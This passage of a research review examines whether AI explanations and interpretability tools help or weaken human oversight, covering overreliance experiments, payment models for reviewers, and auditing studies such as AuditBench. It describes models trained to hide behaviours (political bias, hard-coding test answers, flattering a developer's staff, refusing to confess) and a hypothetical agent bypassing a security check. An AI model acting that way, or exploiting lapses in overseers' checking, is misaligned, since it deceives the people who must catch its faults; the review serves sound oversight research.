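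A confusing or meandering trace may therefore have made people more careful, and if so, tidying it up could make them less careful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users something closer to a summary, and the group that saw summaries did only slightly better than the group that saw the answer alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also gather evidence for a person without recommending an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a task close to real oversight, checking whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a judgement and reported its confidence.

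The AI fact-checker was right on 88% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people working without help were right on 75%. The researchers therefore used the AI's answers where its confidence was high and gave people the 280 sentences where it was lowest. The AI was right on only 60% of these, which made them a good test of whether people could use its work without copying its mistakes.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, checked the difficult sentences. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The most useful combination was search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or judgement. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden judgement was right. People who saw it were correct 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the evidence were correct 64% of the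 time, compared with 62% for people without help, a difference that could be chance.

Showing people everything except the AI's confidence raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the AI's judgement with a confidence score but no reasoning also harmed accuracy. Showing the judgement alone did not significantly harm it, and a list of search results without quotations made little difference either way.

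The quotations probably worked because they were easy to check and partly independent of the AI's conclusion. The software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, so the model could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one. The AI could also find the right passage but misread it, and a person who saw only the passage might then do better than the AI. Jain and colleagues point out that their test didn't separate these cases from ones where the evidence itself was bad.

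Jain and colleagues also tested a form of debate, in which people saw one full analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. This didn't increase overreliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. Palod and colleagues' exam experiment had a more favourable result for two-sided arguments, but it compared them with an AI answer alone, whereas Jain and colleagues compared debate with no AI help. The debate also contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and people may have ignored it.

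#### The effect of practice

By a later round of the experiment, the pool of fact-checkers had gained practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its judgement and confidence, now made them less accurate overall.

A company that tests an interpretability tool on new reviewers could therefore get a misleading result. The tool may help them at first, because they don't yet know how to do the job, but hinder them once they do. But the fact-checkers were recruited from an online platform, so the experiment does not show how experienced professionals would respond.

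Before that round, Jain and colleagues had found that people and the AI could do better together than either alone. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people shown quotations decided the rest, the combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no AI help. Some of this two-point gain may have come from practice, because the researchers collected the votes with quotations later and let earlier participants return.

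#### Showing the likeliest answers

Jain also led a broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It had more than 420 participants and used questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception, with AI answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

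This raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. Accuracy rose 17 points on questions where the AI's first choice was right but only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The researchers describe this as overreliance, but people's accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong. The suggestions did little to help people correct the AI, but the study did not show that they made people accept more errors.

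Participants' behaviour was consistent with the cost-benefit account. The suggestions helped when they narrowed a long document to a specific claim people could look up. On tedious questions, some people relied on the suggestions without checking them. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and asking people to answer those on which the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not improve on any of the three sets of questions about deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from a small number of questions, but the failure matters for oversight because it shows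 that a tool can make each check easy and still direct people to the wrong checks.

Dividing up the work by giving people the cases where the AI is unsure helps only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all the questions, combining human and AI answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

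### Committing to a judgement first

A company can change when people see an AI's output, rather than what the output contains. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can rely on an AI. One design asks for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and another makes the person wait before reading the explanation. On the cost-benefit account, these designs make it harder to save effort by accepting the AI's answer, because the person has to do some of the work anyway.

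Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, people accepted fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that surveyed its reviewers might therefore drop the version that worked best.

Forcing people to think before they accept an AI's answer leads them to reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Persuasive explanations do roughly the reverse, leading people to accept more of both. Forcing is therefore worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, but not when the errors are minor and the AI is nearly always right.

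People who give an answer before seeing an explanation can still be misled by a bad one. The medical students in Wuhan all answered first, and wrong explanations still led many of them to abandon the correct drug. The dermatology experiment found only tentative evidence that diagnosing first made physicians defer less.

A code reviewer could form an independent judgement by writing down what a correct fix should do, and how she would test it, before she opens the agent's change. That takes much less time than writing the fix herself and gives her something to compare the change with. It would also stop the agent's explanation from determining which tests she thinks of. None of these experiments tested this approach on code, and it would add time to every review, including reviews of the many changes that are sound.

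### The average effect of explanations

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate an average effect. The studies covered three kinds of explanation. Some showed which parts of the input mattered, some gave similar examples, and some described how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

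People who had AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Nearly all of that benefit came from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move a person from the middle of the group without explanations to ahead of about 54% of it. An earlier version of this analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), found the same average gain from 14 papers, but with so few studies the gain could have been chance.

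Even this small benefit may be overestimated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poor random assignment, dropped participants and selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Average gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, which could also be due to chance. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain, but these results give little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations in general.

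Haag found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation. This does not contradict the maze experiments, because explanations of the same kind can differ in how easy they are to check. A highlight that shows a route crossing a wall and a heat map on a mole would both count as showing what mattered in the input, but the highlight is easier to check. A meta-analysis that sorted studies by how much effort the explanation saved would be a better test of the cost-benefit account.

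The average is also weak evidence about overreliance, because Haag measured the share of all decisions that people got right. As with the medical students, that share can rise even if explanations make people do worse when the AI is wrong.

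## Do overseers check less, or are they just persuaded?

The code reviewer in the earlier example caught 12 of 20 faulty changes without an interpretability tool and 8 with one. Suppose that without the tool she tested 15 of the faulty changes and recognised the fault in 12 of them, or 80%. With the tool, she might test only 10 and still recognise 80% of the faults, catching 8. Or she might test all 15 but recognise only 8 faults, because the tool's explanation persuaded her that the other 7 changes were sound. Her approvals would look the same in both cases, and most experiments on explanations record only people's answers, so they can't show whether people checked less or were persuaded.

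Researchers' terms don't separate checking less from being persuaded. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and used "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably because researchers disagree about whether they are distinct. Some researchers attribute the errors to limited attention, others to a preference for saving effort.

### Measuring effort

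Researchers can measure checking by timing people, counting the sources they open or recording whether they run a second check. They can also make checking an explicit choice, as in the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), where participants decide for each claim whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Or they can remove the effort of checking. If a reviewer approves a change when the evidence of a fault is already on the screen, she wasn't saving effort. In the maze experiments, nobody accepted a wrong route once its colour showed where it crossed a wall, which suggests that saving effort explained many of the earlier mistakes.

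Time is the easiest of these to record, but it can be misleading. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. Some participants read that the disease was mild, while others read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus if they did badly. The people with more at stake spent longer on each picture but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

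In the low-stakes group, people whose first answer was right were more likely to resist wrong advice when they took longer. Johnson describes this pattern as reversing under high stakes, but the estimates imply only that extra time stopped helping. People may have spent that time worrying, or looking again at symptoms they couldn't interpret. So if a company's reviewers slowed down after it bought a tool, it couldn't conclude that they were checking more effectively.

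People can complete a required check without paying attention, so requiring one doesn't solve the problem. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) recommends measuring engagement separately from whether the answer is correct. A reviewer can reject a faulty change by luck, or study it carefully and still miss the fault.

### What people do when an AI helps them

The largest experiment that directly measured how much people check gave them an AI's predictions without explanations. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, and collected 80,000 judgements in the main test. Participants could look things up. For some statements, they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true.

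When people saw this figure, they used outside sources 9% less and clicked on Google 11% less. They spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each statement, down from 48.3, but their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Their effort fell most when the AI was confident, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort did little harm.

These people checked less, but on average they did not rely on the AI too much. When the AI was confident, they would have scored higher by simply following it, but they gave too much weight to their own impressions.

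Effort can fall much further. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI assessments reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%.

There is less evidence about explanations, and it is mixed. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes an experiment in which explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect answers. The review suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas a source makes it easier to check.

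*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded link clicks and web searches while people used a language model that marked where it was uncertain. When the model marked individual words or parts of words, people agreed with it more but did not check significantly less than the comparison group. People checked less when it marked uncertainty at the level of relations. One participant who saw that version gave this reason for not verifying the answer: "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Because agreement and checking changed under different designs, a study that measured only agreement would have missed the drop in checking.

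#### Where doctors look

Eye tracking can show whether people return to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card explaining which part of the X-ray to inspect and what signs to look for. The card did not add another diagnosis or a confidence score.

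When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card checked its advice more. They looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. Some of the increase may have come from following the card's directions, and looking at an X-ray doesn't guarantee noticing the error. But the result fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made checking easier.

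The result was less encouraging in a more realistic study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient. They chose drug doses, saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their minds. Their eyes settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe.

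Nearly all of this difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at each explanation slightly more in the unsafe cases (94 times compared with 75), but the study was too small to distinguish this from chance. Their own medical knowledge may have alerted them to the danger, with little help from the explanations. How much they looked at an explanation was also unrelated to how useful they said it was. Every doctor saw explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have checked more without them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a similar simulation, in which doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones but still let some unsafe ones through.

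### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to find out why explanations change how much people rely on AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, they asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing an AI's, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

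The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person. After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Each figure in the table is the estimated change in these harmful switches, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in perceived clarity.

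| Route | Change in harmful switches |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI clearer also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and these attitudes were associated with enough additional harmful switches to outweigh that reduction.

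The responsibility route resembles moral hazard, since someone who feels a mistake would be the AI's fault has less reason to look for one. The trust route could work through persuasion or through people checking less. Matschak and colleagues did not measure how closely people examined each case, and they recommend that future studies use eye tracking and mouse tracking.

The causal evidence is also weak, although the experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations could lead people to make more harmful switches. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but they could not assign how clear, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. The explanations made the AI seem only modestly clearer. People who saw them did make more harmful switches, but the correlation was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance in a group of 200. And because the questionnaire came last,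 people who had often followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it was responsible.

### Developers who check the plan

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that current AI agents are poorly designed for human oversight. An agent may ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

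The evidence for these shortcuts comes from an interview study that shares an author with that paper. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at one technology company. Several judged the agent's work largely by its plan. "I just look at the plan", one said, and added that he didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading but relies on the agent having followed the plan.

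Developers also relied on passing tests, trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar technology, and skimmed its summaries. One compared the agent's stated reasons with its summary of the changes and concluded that it had done the right thing "based on what it said". This comparison would not reveal a fault missing from both accounts.

These are clearer signs of reduced checking than any acceptance rate, because the developers described work they no longer did. But the interviews can't show how many faults they missed, or how much code they would have read without a plan from the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary when there is more code than anyone can read closely. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

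Overseers can check everything and still lack the skill to judge it. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged reliance on AI can create the same problem for experts by eroding the skills they need to judge its work. If this happened to the reviewer in the example at the start of this section, she would still test 15 faulty changes but recognise fewer faults, even though no explanation had persuaded her. To rule this out, a company would need to test its reviewers' skills without the tool.

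### Paying someone to keep looking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's model explains why a sensible person might check less as an AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A company gives a worker AI output that is wrong with probability *p*. The worker can submit the output as is or check it, which takes effort. The company can't observe her effort, so it pays her according to whether the final output is correct.

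In the simplest case, a check costs her *c* in time and trouble and catches an error with probability *q*. The company pays her *R* for each correct output and nothing for an incorrect one. If she never checks, she earns *R* whenever the AI is right, which is an average of *R*(1 − *p*). If she checks, she also earns *R* when the AI is wrong and she catches the error. This adds *R* × *p* × *q* to her average pay, so checking is worthwhile for her only if

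*R* × *p* × *q* ≥ *c*, or *R* ≥ *c* ÷ (*p* × *q*).

Suppose a check costs her $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $1,000.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output needed to make her check | Average loss prevented by a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $80 |
| 1% | $250 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $0.80 |

Checking is worthwhile at a 10% error rate, because the company pays about $25 per output to prevent an average loss of $80. At 0.1%, a check takes more effort than it saves, so no one has a reason to do it.

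The paradox appears when the AI makes errors in 1% of its outputs. A check is still worth doing, because it takes $2 of effort and prevents an average loss of $8. But the company would have to pay the worker nearly $250 per output to get her to check. Most of that money would reward her for the AI's accuracy, since a worker who never checked would still collect the reward on 99 outputs in 100. The company can't recover the money by fining her for errors, because the model doesn't allow negative pay. It therefore does better to stop paying for checks and accept the losses.

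More elaborate payment rules might help. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether final outputs are correct, the cost of sustaining any given effort still grows without limit as errors become rarer. But for a worker who values every extra dollar equally, their proof shows only that the cost grows at least in line with the logarithm of 1/*p*. That logarithm triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the reward in the table rises a hundredfold.

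Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If the company plants an error in 5% of outputs and pays $50 for each one she catches, a check earns her an average of $2 (0.05 × 0.8 × $50), however rarely the AI itself makes errors. The company could also use the planted errors to measure her vigilance. The method works only if she can't tell planted errors from the AI's own.

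An interpretability tool could give her less reason to check by removing faults before she sees the code, which lowers *p*. It could also make checking more worthwhile by showing her where to look, which lowers *c*. If the tool cut the cost of a check from $2 to 20 cents, the reward needed at a 1% error rate would fall from $250 to $25. Drawing on Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly says that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail.

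### When checking less is a mistake

In the example, skipping a check makes sense for everyone when the effort of checking outweighs the loss it would prevent. Better AI makes this more common. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A person could therefore stop checking most answers on such a task without being careless.

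Skipping a check becomes a mistake when the reviewer misjudges how reliable the AI or the tool is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misperceptions of an AI's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI leads to better joint results. Suppose that 1% of code changes are faulty and an interpretability tool flags half of the faulty ones, with no false alarms. About 0.5% of the unflagged changes are then faulty. If checking an unflagged change takes $2 of effort and prevents an average loss of $4, the check is worth doing. But a reviewer who believes that the tool catches 90% of faults will put the remaining risk at 0.1% and the value of a check at 80 cents, so she will skip it, which would be sensible if her belief were true.

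She may also fully understand the risk but bear too little of it. If nobody pays her to do an $8 check, skipping it is rational for her, but at a 1% error rate the company loses money. If the errors harm customers and the company doesn't pay for that harm, the company may not want her to check either.

Finally, a check that finds nothing can still be useful, because it keeps the reviewer in practice and can reveal that the AI's error rate has changed. The calculation for a single output leaves out these benefits, so a reviewer could be right to skip each check taken separately but end up unable to recognise a serious fault.

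### How much of this is risk compensation?

The AI's prediction gave the fact-checkers evidence about the statement, so they needed less from elsewhere, and their accuracy rose. Their drop in checking is therefore mostly not risk compensation. The responsibility effect that Matschak and colleagues describe is closer to moral hazard.

Persuasion, which isn't a loss of vigilance, probably causes some of the errors people make when they see explanations. People accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot when its explanations contradicted themselves, which suggests they had read the explanations and responded to their content.

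The developers who read plans instead of code are a better example of risk compensation. They could see the plan, saved time by relying on it and were free to skip the code, so they met Hedlund's conditions for compensation. But they also had more code than they could read, and might have skimmed it even without a plan. The evidence so far makes risk compensation a plausible explanation for part of the reduction in checking, but isn't enough to estimate how large that part is.

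An experiment could estimate the effect of lost vigilance by changing what people believe about a tool while keeping everything else they see the same. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes a similar design for studying how people learn from an AI assistant, in which everyone sees the same verdicts and explanations but some people are told that the assistant makes mistakes. For code review, researchers could plant the same faults for all reviewers but tell only half of them that a tool was screening every change in the background. If the reviewers who believed in the screening missed more of the planted faults, the difference would show how many they missed because they were less vigilant.

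## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden faults?

Most people in the experiments so far judged an AI's answers one at a time. An auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model, often without knowing what kind of fault to look for. Auditors are usually specialists who know how models work, so they might benefit more from interpretability tools than medical students or online fact-checkers do, and be harder to mislead.

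### Data scientists and their charts

An early test was discouraging. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, such as badly filled-in missing values. They then watched 11 data scientists use an interpretability tool on a model with problems of this kind. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predicted chance of a high income spiked at that age.

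Each participant had one of two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, affects the predictions. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant accepted it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, although the researchers asked about the relevant data directly and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

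Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content. But they rated the model about as ready to deploy as the others did, and few people in either group mentioned suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated the model's readiness to deploy above neutral. No more than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the three kinds of chart.

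MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported that the tools had made participants more eager to deploy the models. The study can't show this, because every participant had a tool. Some justified deployment by the model's performance figures or their own intuition, and might have been just as eager without a tool. The study does show that specialists can trust a display they don't understand, and that many would deploy a model even when the display makes no sense.

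Skill seemed to help, as people with more machine learning experience and people who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, a 2021 study of a different tool, most of the ten practitioners successfully used the tool to answer questions, though they struggled with some of the background concepts. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need good tutorials.

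### Faults planted in language models

Auditors of language models look for less obvious faults, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models for testing auditing tools, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by training each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then giving it either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

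The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one more tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each set-up.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
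|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual kinds of prompt, written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same kinds of prompt, written in bulk by a second model | 51.6–58.0% |

In an earlier summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone. The three best tools only prompted the model and did not use its activations. One of them made the model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the users it invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

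Five other tools used activations. Three were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows the words the model would predict from its activations partway through the network. The other two were "steering" tools, which alter the activations to make a model more honest or more likely to confess. The table shows how the five tools changed the average success rate compared with chat alone.

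| How the model learned its behaviour | Weaker training not to confess | Stronger training not to confess |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Little change | −3.8 points |

These averages make most of the tools look worse than they were, because they include honesty steering, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The other four tools raised success by about 11 points on the easiest models and about three points across all models. But even on the easiest models, the best prompting tools did better.

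Interpretability tools helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone. When a sparse autoencoder showed entries about AI governance and regulation, the agent asked about those topics and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes.

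On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training not to confess, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised success by more than 2.1 points. Auditors most need help with models that hide their faults well, but nobody knows which of the four versions is most like a future model with an unplanted fault. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may also leave unusually readable traces in its activations, so the tools could do worse on unplanted faults.

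### Why an accurate tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, for example by asking another model whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but gave the agent little help. The researchers suggest three reasons.

Agents underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue raw text, the agent never did. When the agent could choose the opening words of the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. This is why having a second model write the prompts in bulk helped.

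Noisy tools also distracted the agent. In one set-up, it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that puts models through prepared scenarios. The agent then questioned the model directly only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of the runs it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped it find models that deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but it became much worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

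Petri is not an interpretability tool, but this result resembles the reduced checking that such tools might cause. When the agent had information from elsewhere, it asked fewer questions and missed faults it would usually have found. This doesn't show that the agent felt safer, since it had a fixed budget for its own writing and may have spent much of it on the summaries.

Finally, agents often failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed entries about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for hard-coding. The model that judged the tools' output already knew which behaviour to look for, which makes a clue much easier to recognise.

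Testing a tool on its own can therefore exaggerate how useful it is to an auditor. Researchers still use such tests because they are much cheaper. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, an activation oracle scores well if its descriptions are relevant to the planted fault. A high score is encouraging, but it doesn't mean an auditor who didn't know about the fault would find it.

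Some of these failures may come from the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the packaging of a tool to matter less for a more capable agent. The next experiment used stronger models and still found no benefit.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation readings help explain odd behaviour that arises naturally. They had helped create some of the tools they tested, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

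In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrongly described the function's highest possible result in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma had wrongly treated "max" as an upper limit because of the names.

The researchers built an automated system, CHIVE, to find thousands of cases like this. It collects a model's responses to real users' prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For each test question, a second AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a description of one of these edits, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear,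 the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

Some predictors saw only the conversation transcript. Others could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table shows the probability that a predictor would rate a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen edit that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

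| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help when the researchers studied a second model, allowed more consultations, or left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better ways of using them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that activation oracles do not clearly help AI agents investigate models, but it cites this same experiment.

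#### Why the readings didn't reveal causes

Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing whether a particular part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The readings usually mentioned both the part and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but not the causal connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the natural-language autoencoder's reading described one thing as causing the other.

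The predictor therefore had to guess at causes from ideas that appeared together. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated part of the prompt. The autoencoder's readings were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. When it had only the transcript, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

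Readings sometimes did help. In one case, Gemma wrongly said that a snippet of code was a trick to stop the computer from optimising it. From the transcript, the surrounding code seemed to have caused the mistake, but the readings repeated the same stock phrase about optimisation throughout and contained nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the mistake even if it saw the snippet alone.

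Failures offset successes like this one. When a reading from the natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's answer, the change was usually towards "this edit will have no effect". The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. When the readings didn't mention a cause, the predictor seems to have taken that as evidence that there was none. An auditor who made this mistake could dismiss a correct suspicion.

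Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones because training a model on one narrow behaviour can make it activate ideas unrelated to the prompt. In the model trained to play Taboo, for instance, the secret word was active even though nobody had mentioned it. An auditor can look for ideas that seem out of place, but natural faults are often caused by something in the prompt, so the ideas involved don't stand out.

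#### Would the tools do better on harder cases?

In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to the cases where auditors most want these tools. Anyone who can run the model can answer the test questions by editing the prompt, without an interpretability tool. The tools matter more when no such check is possible, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model privately suspected it was being tested.

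Most of the behaviours in the test were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations. Auditors often want to know what a model believed, not what it would have done with a different prompt. They can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in the test.

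These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work on harder cases. Claims about what an agent believed also often depend on claims about what caused its behavior. Suppose a reading suggests that an agent thought it had permission to bypass a security check. This is reassuring only if the agent would have respected the check if it had thought it lacked permission. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on readings, including those in developers' published reports on new models, as only suggestive.

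Another defence is that the tools are for finding hypotheses, which an auditor then tests in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four case studies from the paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models that predate the paper, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause found with the tool was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test didn't cover searching thousands of transcripts for something worth investigating, where the tools might still help an auditor.

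### What AI auditors leave unknown about people

The auditors in both experiments were AI models, and people might do better or worse with the same tools. A human specialist might recognise a clue that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, or know when to distrust a reading. But the tools can produce thousands of words for one question, and a tired person might skim them or accept the first reading that seems to make sense.

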